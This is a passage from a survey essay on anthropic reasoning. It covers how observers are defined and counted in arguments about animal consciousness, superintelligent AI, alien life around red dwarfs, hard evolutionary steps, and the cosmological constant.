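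The step also obscures how many animals the argument counts against. Standish regards 90 per cent as too weak to rule out consciousness in all mammals, but the direct calculation counts against consciousness in shrews almost as firmly as his own method counts against it in ants. If the rival hypothesis were that only humans are conscious, your being human would count against consciousness in dogs and chimpanzees too. The hypothesis that limits consciousness to the smallest class containing you always gains the most, which is why Lacki complained that the same reasoning supports solipsism. Only the prior can keep the argument from favouring such narrow classes. Someone who begins 99.9 per cent sure that all mammals are conscious will still be about 93 per cent sure after the direct calculation.

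### Bacteria as observers

Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural Intelligence and Anthropic Reasoning*, counts every organism from bacteria up as an observer. Brandon Carter, who introduced the anthropic principle, later suggested that "cognition principle" might have been a better name. Slijepcevic therefore equates observing with cognition, and draws on four schools of biology in which cognition doesn't require neurons. On this view, a bacterium that detects sugar and responds to it is an observer. Slijepcevic treats viruses as borderline cases, or "proto-observers", because they can't act independently of living cells.

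Slijepcevic also argues that all the bacteria on Earth together form a "true observer", able to observe and communicate on a cosmic scale. They sense sunlight, they "reflect" on it by using it to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, and they may exchange microbes and viruses with other worlds. The claim about exchange depends on panspermia, the unproven hypothesis that life spreads through space in comets or in rock knocked off planets. The comparison between photosynthesis and reflection is also strained, since a solar panel that charges a battery seems to do something similar.

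Slijepcevic counts microbes as observers. If you could have been any of his observers, being human would be extremely unlikely. He estimates that a human body contains 400 trillion microbes, so a random draw from you and your own microbes would have about a 1 in 400 trillion chance of picking you. Standish would take that as overwhelming evidence that microbes don't belong among the observers you could have been.

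But Standish and Slijepcevic mean different things by "observer". Standish means a conscious being that you might have been, while Slijepcevic means any living thing that senses its surroundings and responds. Slijepcevic says this doesn't require human-type consciousness. Slijepcevic also treats each species as a separate reference class. On that view, a human observer is certain to be human, so Standish can't use the fact of being human to infer which other animals are conscious. Both could be right about bacteria, which might be observers in Slijepcevic's sense without being conscious.

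### Weighting observers by the size of their minds

You can accept that a great many animals are conscious without finding it strange to be human. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, does this by changing the random draw to the "Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption", under which you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random, with each moment's chance proportional to its amount of consciousness. A human moment would then be more likely to be drawn than a mouse moment. Pereira compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

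Pereira's rule also avoids an awkward jump, because a creature's weight rises smoothly from zero. If every observer counted equally, a creature with the faintest trace of experience would count as much as a person, while one with slightly less would count for nothing.

The physicist Don Page had raised a similar possibility in the 1990s. In *Sensible Quantum Mechanics*, he asks whether "brighter brains" produce a larger measure of perceptions, and whether this explains why you find yourself human and not an insect.

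For humans to have as much consciousness in total as ants, each human would need about 2.5 million times as much as an ant. Whether we do depends on what we measure. According to *Consciousness* (2014), the human brain has 86 billion neurons. If an ant has 250,000, all ants together have about seven times as many neurons as all humans, and a neuron drawn at random from the two groups has about a one in eight chance of being human. By that measure, being human would be only mildly surprising.

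However, 69 billion of our neurons are in the cerebellum, which apparently has little to do with consciousness. If we exclude those, the chance of being human falls to about one in 38, whereas weighting by dry mass gave five in six. We might have to exclude many of the ants' neurons too, since *Consciousness* leaves open whether the central part of a bee's brain is more like our cerebellum or our cortex. If the soil holds 4 × 10^20 nematodes, they have more than a hundred times as many neurons as all humans combined, so counting them would make the chance much smaller.

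Pereira hopes that a proper measure will settle this, and suggests Φ (phi), integrated information theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has. But nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain. As with measures that treat life as a matter of degree, the weighting also works only if the ratios are meaningful, so that one creature can have 2.5 million times as much experience as another.

### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

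If small minds count for little, very large ones should count for a lot. Pereira applies this to "AI++", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. If we create one AI++, we or other AI++s will create many.
2. If there are many, their experiences will make up most of the consciousness that ever exists.
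3. They probably don't make up most of it, because our own minds should be fairly typical.

Pereira concludes that we will probably not create an AI++.

The first premise matters less than it seems, since a single enormous AI could dominate just as well as many smaller ones. Pereira mainly worries that future computers might instead run simulations full of human-level minds, which would keep minds like ours typical. He replies that no computer can simulate the whole of its own universe in real time, because the simulation would have to contain the computer itself. That is true, but a simulation of human minds needs to include only as much of the world as those minds experience. Pereira concedes that simulated beings could outnumber real ones if the programmers left out much of the surrounding world, but he answers that such beings would lead impoverished lives, unlike ours. The beings might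 not notice anything missing, however, if the program filled in details only where someone was looking.

The second premise requires these machines to be conscious, and to be more conscious the more intelligent they are. Pereira defends the possibility of machine consciousness against the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word, and argues that computers understand no more than the man does. Pereira responds that single neurons don't understand anything either, and that even Searle thinks a machine with the right physical make-up could be conscious. But the argument works only if the machines we actually build are conscious, which is a stronger claim than that a machine could be.

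Pereira's own candidate for the measure, Φ from integrated information theory, creates a problem here. Φ depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs, and supporters of the theory expect conventional computers to have very little of it. If they are right, a superintelligence running on ordinary chips could be capable of almost anything and still get less weight than a mouse.

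The third premise comes from the sampling rule. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that AI++s will dominate, and that if they do, human experience will be a millionth of the total. Under this rule, finding yourself human reduces your confidence from 99 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Pereira claims only a "reduced likelihood", but a change this large would outweigh almost any evidence from computer science.

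SIA would cancel this reasoning if it used the same weights, because it would favor hypotheses with more consciousness by exactly as much as the reasoning disfavors them. Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, acknowledges that SIA cancels the doomsday argument in this way, but prefers a principle that doesn't.

Even if all three premises hold, they support a conclusion about the universe, not about Earth. Pereira says his argument concerns how much consciousness AI++s have across all civilisations. We could build an AI++ without making human minds untypical, as long as few other civilisations built one. To conclude that we probably won't build one, we also have to assume that our civilisation is typical.

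### Conscious machines that outnumber us

Pereira's evidence fits equally well with a future in which superintelligent machines are common but not conscious. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a blog post, draws this conclusion for a future in which people build advanced AI, fail to control it, and it takes over the universe. If those machines were conscious, a random observer would almost certainly be one of them rather than a human. The post presents the idea as a musing, and says it is more likely that anthropic reasoning is a bad way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it.

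Page had reached a more moderate conclusion. *Probabilities Don't Matter* suggests that if machines colonise the galaxy and greatly outnumber us, we may find ourselves human because human brains are much more efficient than machines are at producing conscious perceptions. The amount of consciousness would then not simply increase with intelligence. *Mindless Sensationalism* adds that if it does, the colonising machines may not be very intelligent.

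An observer who finds herself human can infer that conscious superintelligences will be rare, or that superintelligences will have few experiences or none. Each possibility makes her being human unsurprising, so that fact can't help her choose between them. Pereira's conclusion about whether engineers will succeed therefore depends on a prior belief that the machines would be conscious.

A comment on the blog post gives a numerical example. In universe A, 10^11 humans create 10^50 conscious AIs. In universe B, the same number of humans create AIs that are not conscious. A human who starts with even odds and uses SSA becomes practically certain of being in B. With SIA, the odds start at 10^39 to 1 in favor of A, but being human favors B by the same factor, so the two universes end up equally likely. The commenter prefers SIA's answer because each universe contains half of the humans, so half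 of those who confidently chose B would be wrong.

That objection assumes that both universes exist. But whether a given kind of machine is conscious is presumably the same everywhere, so either every human who chose B is right or every one is wrong, and counting winners doesn't show that even odds are correct. The objection would be fair if a coin toss decided, in each of many universes, whether its AIs were conscious. Pereira makes a similar distinction. SSA gives the same answers as SIA if both outcomes of a coin toss exist somewhere, but different answers if the hypotheses describe what happens in all worlds.

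Other authors expect artificial observers to outnumber us and don't see this as a problem. In *The Universe Learning Itself*, Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) define observers by what they do, as systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, build internal models of their environment, and use those models to guide their actions. They say that if civilisations commonly build machines that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer may be more likely to be artificial than biological.

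They don't ask why, in that case, we are biological. Their definition makes the question less pressing because it doesn't mention consciousness, and you couldn't have found yourself to be a being without experiences. The definition also has some odd results. A chatbot may fail the test of self-maintenance because it depends on its owners for electricity and repairs. A bacterium passes that test and, on Slijepcevic's account, the other two, so under this definition a randomly chosen observer would most likely be a microbe.

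### Conscious aliens and machines that mimic

Standish's reasoning tends to lower the estimated number of conscious beings. Schwitzgebel and Pober also start from our own case, but their argument raises the estimate. They call beings "behaviorally sophisticated" if they are capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not they are conscious. They assume that such beings evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They refuse to assume without evidence that we were lucky enough to be among the very few conscious ones.

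This doesn't yet show that nearly all such aliens are conscious. If only a tenth of them were, we would be only slightly lucky to be conscious ourselves. So Schwitzgebel and Pober add that a division between conscious and unconscious species shouldn't be arbitrary. We should presume that an alien that behaves as we do is conscious unless it differs from us in some important way, such as being unable to learn flexibly or being solid wood inside.

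A numerical example shows why they and Standish reach opposite conclusions. Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species with equal populations. One hypothesis is that all of them are conscious. The rival hypothesis could be that only humans are, or that only one species is, without specifying which. Your evidence is that you are human and conscious.

| You are a random draw from | Rival: only humans are conscious | Rival: only one species is conscious, and it could be any of them |
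|---|---|---|
| All conscious beings | 1,000 to 1 for the rival | No evidence either way |
| All sophisticated beings | No evidence either way | 1,000 to 1 for all being conscious |

Standish's argument is in the top left of the table, and Schwitzgebel and Pober's is in the bottom right. The same evidence can therefore favour either side by 1,000 to 1, or favour neither, depending on which beings you might have been and whether the rival hypothesis singles out humans in advance.

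There is some reason to single out humans over ants, since most people think that if only one kind of animal is conscious, it is more likely to be one with a large brain. There is much less reason to single out humans among a thousand species that all build spacecraft, so Schwitzgebel and Pober's choice of rival seems right for aliens.

They discuss the choice of class. If the class were everything that contains carbon, we would be special in being conscious, since coal isn't. They reply that the principle applies only when we have no independent evidence about whether the class's members are conscious, and we have such evidence about coal. They also see that limiting the class to conscious observers would make their principle useless, because that class excludes any unconscious aliens by definition.

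They extend the argument to simpler creatures. If we are justified in regarding a kind of animal on Earth as conscious, they say, we should also regard alien life of similar complexity as conscious. Our view of antlike aliens should therefore match our view of ants, though the argument can't settle whether ants are conscious.

Machines built to mimic us don't get the same presumption. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would hear it, so the sound isn't evidence that the toy intends anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are a more complicated case of the same thing, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for matching human text. A model's fluent description of joy would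 therefore be unsurprising even if the model had never felt any.

The mimicry argument undercuts the inference from a machine's humanlike behaviour to its consciousness, but it doesn't show that the machine isn't conscious. A butterfly that copies the colours of a poisonous species may happen to be poisonous too, and a machine might need real understanding to imitate us well enough. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training makes models less purely mimics, since it can reward correct answers and successful actions. The argument would not apply to a machine that had learned mainly by pursuing goals in the world.

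Chatbots are also a problem for the argument about aliens. If they count as behaviourally sophisticated but have no experiences, then some sophisticated beings are unconscious, and we may be special. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer three replies: mimics such as chatbots may be rare in the universe, we could exclude them from the class of sophisticated beings, or we could remain agnostic about whether they are conscious. Excluding them seems reasonable, since we know how they came to resemble us, but the result then depends again on which class we choose.

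Schwitzgebel and Pober expect mimics to be rare, partly because an alien civilisation would design its robotic probes to explore and repair themselves, not to charm anyone. So if such probes behave in sophisticated ways, we should presume by default that they are conscious. If Singh and colleagues are right that artificial observers may come to dominate, most conscious beings could be machines like these. Pereira's third premise implies that this is improbable, because it would make human minds atypical. Schwitzgebel and Pober's principle and Pereira's both rest on our not being special, but they lead to different conclusions about a universe full of intelligent probes.

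### How much being human can show about ants

At least three things could explain why you are human even though ants far outnumber humans. Ants may have no experiences. They may have experiences that carry too little weight to matter, as Pereira and Page suggest. Or they may be fully conscious but outside your reference class, because you could never have been an ant.

*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) defines the reference class as the observers similar enough to us that we could have been any of them. It must include at least those whose experiences we couldn't distinguish from our own. No ant has such experiences, however rich its own may be, so someone who uses this minimum class learns nothing about ants from being human. Standish allows for this by saying that readers may take the paper to be about which beings belong in the reference class,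 and not about consciousness.

Suppose you think there is a 25 per cent chance that ants have no experiences, a 25 per cent chance that they are conscious but outside the reference class or given almost no weight in it, and a 50 per cent chance that they are conscious and count as much as you do. Being human practically eliminates the last possibility and leaves the other two equally likely, so the probability that ants are conscious falls from 75 per cent to 50. You can learn about ants from this argument only to the extent that you already believed you could have been one. It can't reduce the probability any further, because you would expect to be human under either of the remaining possibilities.

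Evidence about the ants themselves can distinguish between some of these possibilities. *Consciousness* points out that bees and other insects show flexible, learned behaviour that we would associate with consciousness in people. Such evidence would hardly matter if we thought we could have been an ant and counted every ant equally. Even if we gave ant consciousness even odds before we considered that we are human, a discovery that made it 1,000 times more likely would still leave the odds at 2,500 to 1 against it. The same difficulty arises with the archaeologists who dig up quintillions of Neanderthals, and it is a good reason to doubt that we should think of ourselves as a random draw from a class that includes ants.

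## Alien life: counting individuals, planets or civilisations

Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so astrobiologists sometimes ask what we should expect to find elsewhere if our star, civilisation or history is typical. The answer can depend on whether they count individuals, planets or civilisations, and on which beings they think could have asked the question.

### Our yellow star

About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and dimmer than the Sun. Rocky planets at suitable temperatures seem to be common around them, so Kipping (2021) asks in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* why we don't see a red sun in our sky. Red dwarfs outnumber stars roughly like the Sun by 5 to 1. They also live about 20 times as long on average, which gives intelligence more time to evolve.

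Kipping assumes that intelligence arises at the same constant rate, λ, on every habitable planet. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the chance that intelligence arises there is 1 − e^(−λT). At a high rate, nearly every habitable planet produces intelligence before its star dies, so staying habitable for longer makes almost no difference, and about one inhabited planet in six has a Sun-like star. At a very low rate, a planet that stays habitable 20 times as long is about 20 times as likely to produce intelligence, and the share of inhabited planets with Sun-like stars falls to about one in 100.

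We might just be unusual. If not, Kipping suggests that intelligence may arise much more slowly near red dwarfs (about 100 times more slowly, if it is rare everywhere), that their planets may stay suitable for less than a fifth as long as ours, or that red dwarfs may have fewer habitable planets. Kipping calls a planet "habitable" if it would eventually produce intelligence given unlimited time and steady starlight, which no telescope can check. Apai, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability*, conclude that habitability cannot be defined universally without a universal definition of life.

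These odds count each inhabited planet once, however many individuals live there. Suppose there are 100 inhabited red-dwarf planets with a billion individuals each, and 10 inhabited yellow-star planets with 100 billion each. The last column of the table compares this hypothesis with a rival in which no red-dwarf planets are inhabited.

| What we count | Red-dwarf to yellow-star ratio | Chance of a yellow star | Evidence for the rival |
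|---|---|---|---|
| Planets | 10 to 1 | 9% | 11 to 1 |
| Individuals alive at one time | 1 to 10 | 91% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Individuals over all time, if red-dwarf populations last 20 times as long | 2 to 1 | 33% | 3 to 1 |

The fact that we orbit a yellow star is fairly good evidence that red dwarfs are uninhabited if we count planets, but almost no evidence if we count individuals alive at one time.

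Brewer and colleagues argue for counting individuals, because each individual has their own memories and information to reason from. On their view, our orbiting a yellow star might be evidence only that such stars produce more individuals, not more civilisations. Kipping's way of counting gives the right answer if we expect populations near yellow stars and red dwarfs to be equally large. We have no data on these population sizes, and the puzzle would get worse if planets around red dwarfs had larger populations.

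Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, also considers how early we live. The smallest stars will shine for about 10 trillion years, and we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of that time. Kipping simulated a million stars and counted how many could host observers at each date. The hypothesis that stars below some critical mass never host observers fitted our situation about 1,600 times better than luck did. Another hypothesis, that planets stop being suitable long before their stars die, could explain why we live so early but not why we orbit a yellow star, and it fitted about 33 times worse than a mass limit. If planets stay suitable for 10 billion years, Kipping's calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that stars below 0.34 solar masses have no observers, which would rule out about two-thirds of all stars.

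The factor of 1,600 is less impressive than it looks, because every version of the model with a mass limit has the same number of places for observers near Sun-like stars today. A version therefore does better the fewer places it has anywhere else, and it does best if it excludes every star lighter than the Sun. Solipsism did so well earlier for the same reason. With a mass limit alone, 95 per cent of the probability goes to limits above 0.59 solar masses.

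SIA would cancel the factor completely, as it cancels the shift in the doomsday argument. Kipping recognises that a prior favouring populous universes could outweigh the result, but rejects such priors because data could hardly change them.

Kipping avoids defining "observer", but says that the argument formally applies only to "self-aware, reasoning observers such as ourselves". He nevertheless thinks the simplest explanation for a lack of observers near red dwarfs is a lack of any life there. That is a much bigger claim, because Earth had microbes for about 3 billion years before it had animals, and planets near red dwarfs could remain at that stage. Observations of the planets themselves are a better guide to whether they have life. The James Webb Space Telescope's data on two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with neither having an atmosphere, but are inconclusive.

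### Civilisations that fill galaxies

The choice of what to count matters even more if some civilisations have spread across their galaxies. Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* starts from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Most versions imply an infinite universe, in which some civilisations are billions of years older than ours. Olum estimates that such a civilisation could settle a billion planets with 10 billion individuals on each, or 10^19 individuals, compared with about 10^10 on Earth.

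Suppose 90 per cent of the civilisations that exist now are small ones like ours. The other 10 per cent still contain nearly everyone, so an individual has only about a 1 in 100 million chance of belonging to a small civilisation. Olum concludes that something is wrong with either our picture of the universe and its civilisations or anthropic reasoning.

The conflict disappears if we think of ourselves as a typical civilisation, because nine in ten civilisations are small. Olum doubts that we can reason this way. Dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, but nobody is surprised to live in a large one, since most stars are in large galaxies. Olum also imagines an experiment that assigns people to groups of 10 or 1,000, with equal numbers of each kind of group. A participant has a 99 per cent chance of being in a large group, and discussing this with their group doesn't change that chance.

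The analogy is convincing if members of a galactic civilisation are separate individuals like us, but Olum considers the possibility that they aren't. If each settled planet had a single mind, a galactic civilisation would contain only a billion observers, and about 99 per cent of all observers would belong to small civilisations. This result requires almost every galactic civilisation to have one mind per planet. If even one in 100 million had separate individuals, in Earth-like numbers on each planet, about half of all observers would live in civilisations of that kind.

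Olum also rejects the suggestion that members of large civilisations fall outside our reference class because they no longer wonder about the size of civilisations. By the same logic, we could exclude everyone who had already discovered a particle we were still looking for. Our failure to find it would then give us no evidence about whether it exists. Olum's preferred explanation is a combination of obstacles, such as nuclear war and a lack of interest in expansion. If nine obstacles each stopped nine civilisations in ten, only one in a billion would grow large.

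*Too Early?* relates Olum's problem to Fermi's paradox (why we see no aliens when they have had time to reach us) and to how a galaxy's history affects its civilisations. If galaxies have become hospitable only recently, few civilisations have had time to grow, and a small one could be typical today. This explanation works only if we count observers alive now, because large civilisations would go on expanding, and Olum's problem would return if we counted everyone who will ever live.

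Pimbblet, in *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, tries to remove the conflict by redefining "civilisation". The border of a civilisation can be drawn around a nation, the Earth or the whole galaxy. Pimbblet proposes to include only observers we know of from direct observation. At present, that means people on Earth, so we are typical. If we later met aliens and moved among them, we could redraw the border around both species and be typical again.

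This makes us typical by definition, whatever the rest of the universe contains. It has the same fault as Bostrom's class of black-bearded people, because leaving out everyone who differs from us prevents our own position from being evidence. Pimbblet still concludes that our theories are probably at fault, and that perhaps few civilisations grow large, the universe is finite, or colonising other stars is nearly impossible. But if unobserved aliens don't belong in the class, these suggestions have no conflict to explain. Pimbblet also lists the use of "theoretical observers" as a possible mistake, the only one that the redefinition supports.

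### Life's early start

Arguments from timing don't require counting the individuals on each planet, but they do require defining when life and observers begin. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and life followed within a few hundred million years, which suggests that life starts easily. However, intelligence took roughly another 4 billion years to evolve. If it always takes that long, only planets where life started early have observers, so we would see an early start even if life were extremely rare.

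Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, model the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate, followed by a fixed minimum time for intelligence to evolve. The evidence for a high rate over a very low one is then roughly

(time in which life could have started and still led to us) / (time it took).

In the optimistic case, life could have started at any point in a period of 3 billion years but took only 0.2 billion, so the evidence favours a high rate by 15 to 1. In a more conservative case, life took 0.8 billion years out of a possible 0.9 billion, and the evidence favours a high rate by only 1.1 to 1.

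The definition of an observer affects the result through the minimum evolution time. Raising that minimum from 1 billion to 3.1 billion years, while keeping the other optimistic figures, weakens the evidence from 15:1 to 4.5:1. Spiegel and Turner also found that the answer depended mostly on the prior. Assuming that all rates up to some maximum were equally likely favoured high rates, while assuming that all average waiting times were equally likely favoured low rates.

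Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, gives intelligence its own unknown rate instead of a fixed minimum time. Suppose Earth is habitable for a total time T and life appears within a short time t. If life starts easily, such an early start is almost certain. If life and intelligence are both rare, the chance that life appears this early on a planet that produces both is about 2t/T. (It would be t/T for life alone, but the need to leave time for intelligence makes an early start twice as likely.) The early start therefore favours the hypothesis that life starts easily by a factor of about T/(2t). Kipping proves that faster evolution of intelligence can only strengthen this evidence.

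Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, takes T to be 5.3 billion years. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago then give odds of 3.8 to 1 that life starts easily, and disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. The odds rise to 13 to 1 if the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago, as a recent study estimates.

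Kipping's 2020 paper defines an intelligent observer as one able to date the early evidence for life, predict how long its planet will stay habitable and interpret the results. The exact definition hardly affects the odds. If ours is the first civilisation on Earth, the odds with the 4.2-billion-year date are at least 11.3 to 1 for any value of T. If an unknown civilisation had existed 535 million years ago, the odds would still be at least 10 to 1.

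The definition of life matters much more. If only organisms with complex cells counted as life, the earliest fossils of life would be about 1.65 billion years old, and Kipping's full formula would give odds of only 1.2 to 1.

The odds of 13 to 1 also assume that someone starts undecided. A person who initially thinks life is 1,000 times more likely to be very rare would still favour that view by 77 to 1. Brewer and colleagues agree that the early start doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities. Kipping adds that planets like the early Earth may be rare, even if life would start easily on another one.

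The 2020 analysis gives odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted. The analysis does rule out a very fast rate, because intelligence took billions of years to evolve here.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for why intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable period. He suggested that our evolution depended on a few "hard" steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. On most planets these steps would never all happen, but on the rare planets where they did, they would tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period.

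Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the formulas. If a planet is habitable for a time T and observers require n hard steps, the expected time of step r is rT/(n + 1), and the expected time left after the last step is

T/(n + 1).

When n hard steps all happen within a limited period, their times are spread like n points dropped at random on a line, which divide it into n + 1 gaps of the same average length. This is true however hard each step is, as long as every step is unlikely to happen in that period.

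Carter originally assumed that Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years. We arrived about halfway through, which suggests one hard step, or perhaps two. Later studies predicted that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot to remain habitable in about a billion years. On that basis, Carter raised the estimate to between four and eight steps and preferred five or six. Candidates for the hard steps include the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and civilisation.

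Researchers disagree about which endpoint to use in the "hard-steps" model. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) finds that they have variously applied it to civilisation, *Homo sapiens*, "observerhood" and the building of radio telescopes. These all appeared recently, so the choice among them barely affects the timing, but a wider definition of observers would affect it.

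Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total. If we set the expected time left equal to the actual time left, n is the time elapsed divided by the time left.

| Observers begin with | Time elapsed (billion years) | Time left (billion years) | Estimate of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Nervous systems | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

If each hard step had a one-in-ten chance of happening, planets with observers would be about 70 times as common under the wider definition.

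The two estimates can't both be right, even if nervous systems are an earlier stage on the way to technology. If technology requires 4.5 hard steps, the steps should come about a billion years apart, which would make nervous systems roughly the fourth. Nervous systems come out as step 2.7 only if observers can exist without technology. The difference is a selection effect. If only technological beings count as observers, nervous systems had to evolve early enough to leave time for technology, but that limit doesn't apply if any animal with a nervous system counts.

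Brewer and colleagues suggest that conclusions of this kind may not be sensitive to the definition of intelligence. That seems right for the broad conclusion that a late arrival is weak evidence of a slow process, but not for the number of steps. The number is also uncertain because the steps on any one planet could be far from evenly spaced, and because the biosphere's remaining lifetime is uncertain. Mills and colleagues cite forecasts that Earth's biosphere will last another 1 to 1.9 billion years. The higher figure would lower the estimate for technology from 4.5 steps to 2.4, a slightly bigger change than redefining observers makes.

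### Slow geology or unlikely evolution?

Mills and colleagues argue that we appeared late because, for most of Earth's history, the environment couldn't have supported us. This challenges the reasoning that led Carter to hard steps, since he could see no good reason for our late appearance unless our evolution was improbable.

People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, judging by the highest settlements. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after roughly 91 per cent of Earth's history. Fire in the open air needs about 88 per cent of today's level, so an industrial civilisation based on combustion could not have arisen any earlier. Animals and complex cells need much less oxygen, but the atmosphere probably had too little even for them during the first half of Earth's history.

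Supporters of hard steps point out that some steps, such as the evolution of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that this doesn't make those steps improbable. Other lineages may have evolved something similar and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first organisms to succeed may also have occupied the available habitats, or changed the environment so much that nothing could repeat the step. Plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

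These arguments show that Carter dismissed an alternative too quickly, but not that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the model. Carter had also discussed oxygen in his 2007 paper, where he suggested that its rise was a consequence of a hard step, the evolution of sex. A slow change in the environment doesn't rule out luck if the change depended on an unlikely event in evolution.

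Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model along similar lines but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and complex cells took another billion years or more to transform the planet. Watson adds periods after each step during which the next one can't happen. If these add up to Δ, the estimate becomes

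n = (time elapsed − Δ) / (time left).

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and a Δ of 1.5 billion years, the estimate falls from four steps to between two and three. One of these is the emergence of humans, so only one or two lie in the distant past. Watson's candidates for these earlier steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

Watson also proposes testing for hard steps by looking for oxygen on other planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers may find planets with microbes but will almost certainly not find any with life and oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should eventually develop oxygen, provided they stay habitable long enough. Lifeless chemistry can also produce oxygen, so astronomers would need to look for a gas such as methane alongside it.

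Watson suggests that finding an oxygen-rich planet might falsify the hard-steps hypothesis. It would certainly count against photosynthesis as a hard step, but complex cells or human intelligence could still be hard to evolve. So if only technological beings count as observers, the planet might have abundant life but no observers.

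## Predicting the cosmological constant with different stand-ins for observers

Cosmologists have used the same kind of reasoning to compare whole universes, mainly to explain the cosmological constant, Λ (lambda). This constant is the simplest explanation for why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. It acts as if empty space had an energy density that stays the same as space expands.

### A surprisingly small number

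Physicists expect empty space to contain energy because quantum fields are never completely at rest. The usual rough estimate takes the density of this energy to be the fourth power of the highest energy at which current physics holds. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, explain that this highest energy would have to be about a thousandth of an electronvolt to match the observed Λ. Current physics seems to hold up to perhaps 10 trillion electronvolts, which is 10^16 times higher, so the estimated density is about 10^64 times too large. They call the estimate deeply flawed, but an improved one based on the masses of known particles is nearly as far off.

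We also need to explain the coincidence that the energy density of empty space is now only about 2.3 times the density of matter. Matter thins out as the universe expands and Λ does not, so the energy of empty space was once negligible by comparison and will eventually dominate.

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed an explanation for why the cosmological constant, Λ, is small. Gravity forms galaxies by pulling slightly denser regions together, while Λ pushes everything apart. If Λ were too large, matter would disperse before any galaxies formed, and there would presumably be no observers. So if many universes exist with different values of Λ, observers will find themselves only in those where it is small. String theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of physics, may allow as many as 10^500 kinds of universe.

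Distant galaxies show how large Λ could have been. A galaxy's redshift, z, measures how much the expansion of space has stretched its light. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) explains that matter was (1 + z)³ times denser when the light set out, so a Λ of comparable density would not have prevented the galaxy from forming. Weinberg used a redshift of about 4.5 and got an upper limit of 550 times today's matter density. Astronomers have since found dwarf galaxies at a redshift of 10, which raises the limit to about 5,000 times that density, according to *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*. If every value up to the limit were equally likely, the chance of one as small as ours would be about 1 in 240 with Weinberg's limit and 1 in 2,200 with the newer one.

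### Replacing "life" with something calculable

Weinberg's limit treats all universes with galaxies alike. A more precise prediction needs Bayes' rule, which Trotta and Starkman, in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, write as

P(Λ | life) ∝ P(Λ) × P(life | Λ).

Most authors use a flat prior for P(Λ), which makes all small values equally common. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg defend this by saying that nothing in known physics makes zero a special value. They compare Λ with temperatures in the Antarctic ice, where nothing would make temperatures cluster around or avoid zero degrees Fahrenheit.

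Nobody can calculate the likelihood, P(life | Λ), so physicists use a stand-in that they assume to be proportional to the number of observers. Trotta and Starkman complain that people often skip over this step. They ask whether future generations count as separate observers if we pass our measurements on to them, whether a whole civilisation might be one observer, and what happens if people forget a measurement and make it again.

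### Matter in galaxies

Martel and colleagues assume that the number of astronomers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. They start with the early universe, when matter was spread almost evenly. A region that was denser than average by a fraction δ would eventually collapse if

δ ≥ (729 ρ_Λ / 500 ρ)^(1/3),

where ρ_Λ is the energy density of empty space and ρ is the average density of matter at that early time. Making Λ 1,000 times larger therefore means that only regions with 10 times the excess density can collapse. Such regions are rarer, so less matter ends up in galaxies.

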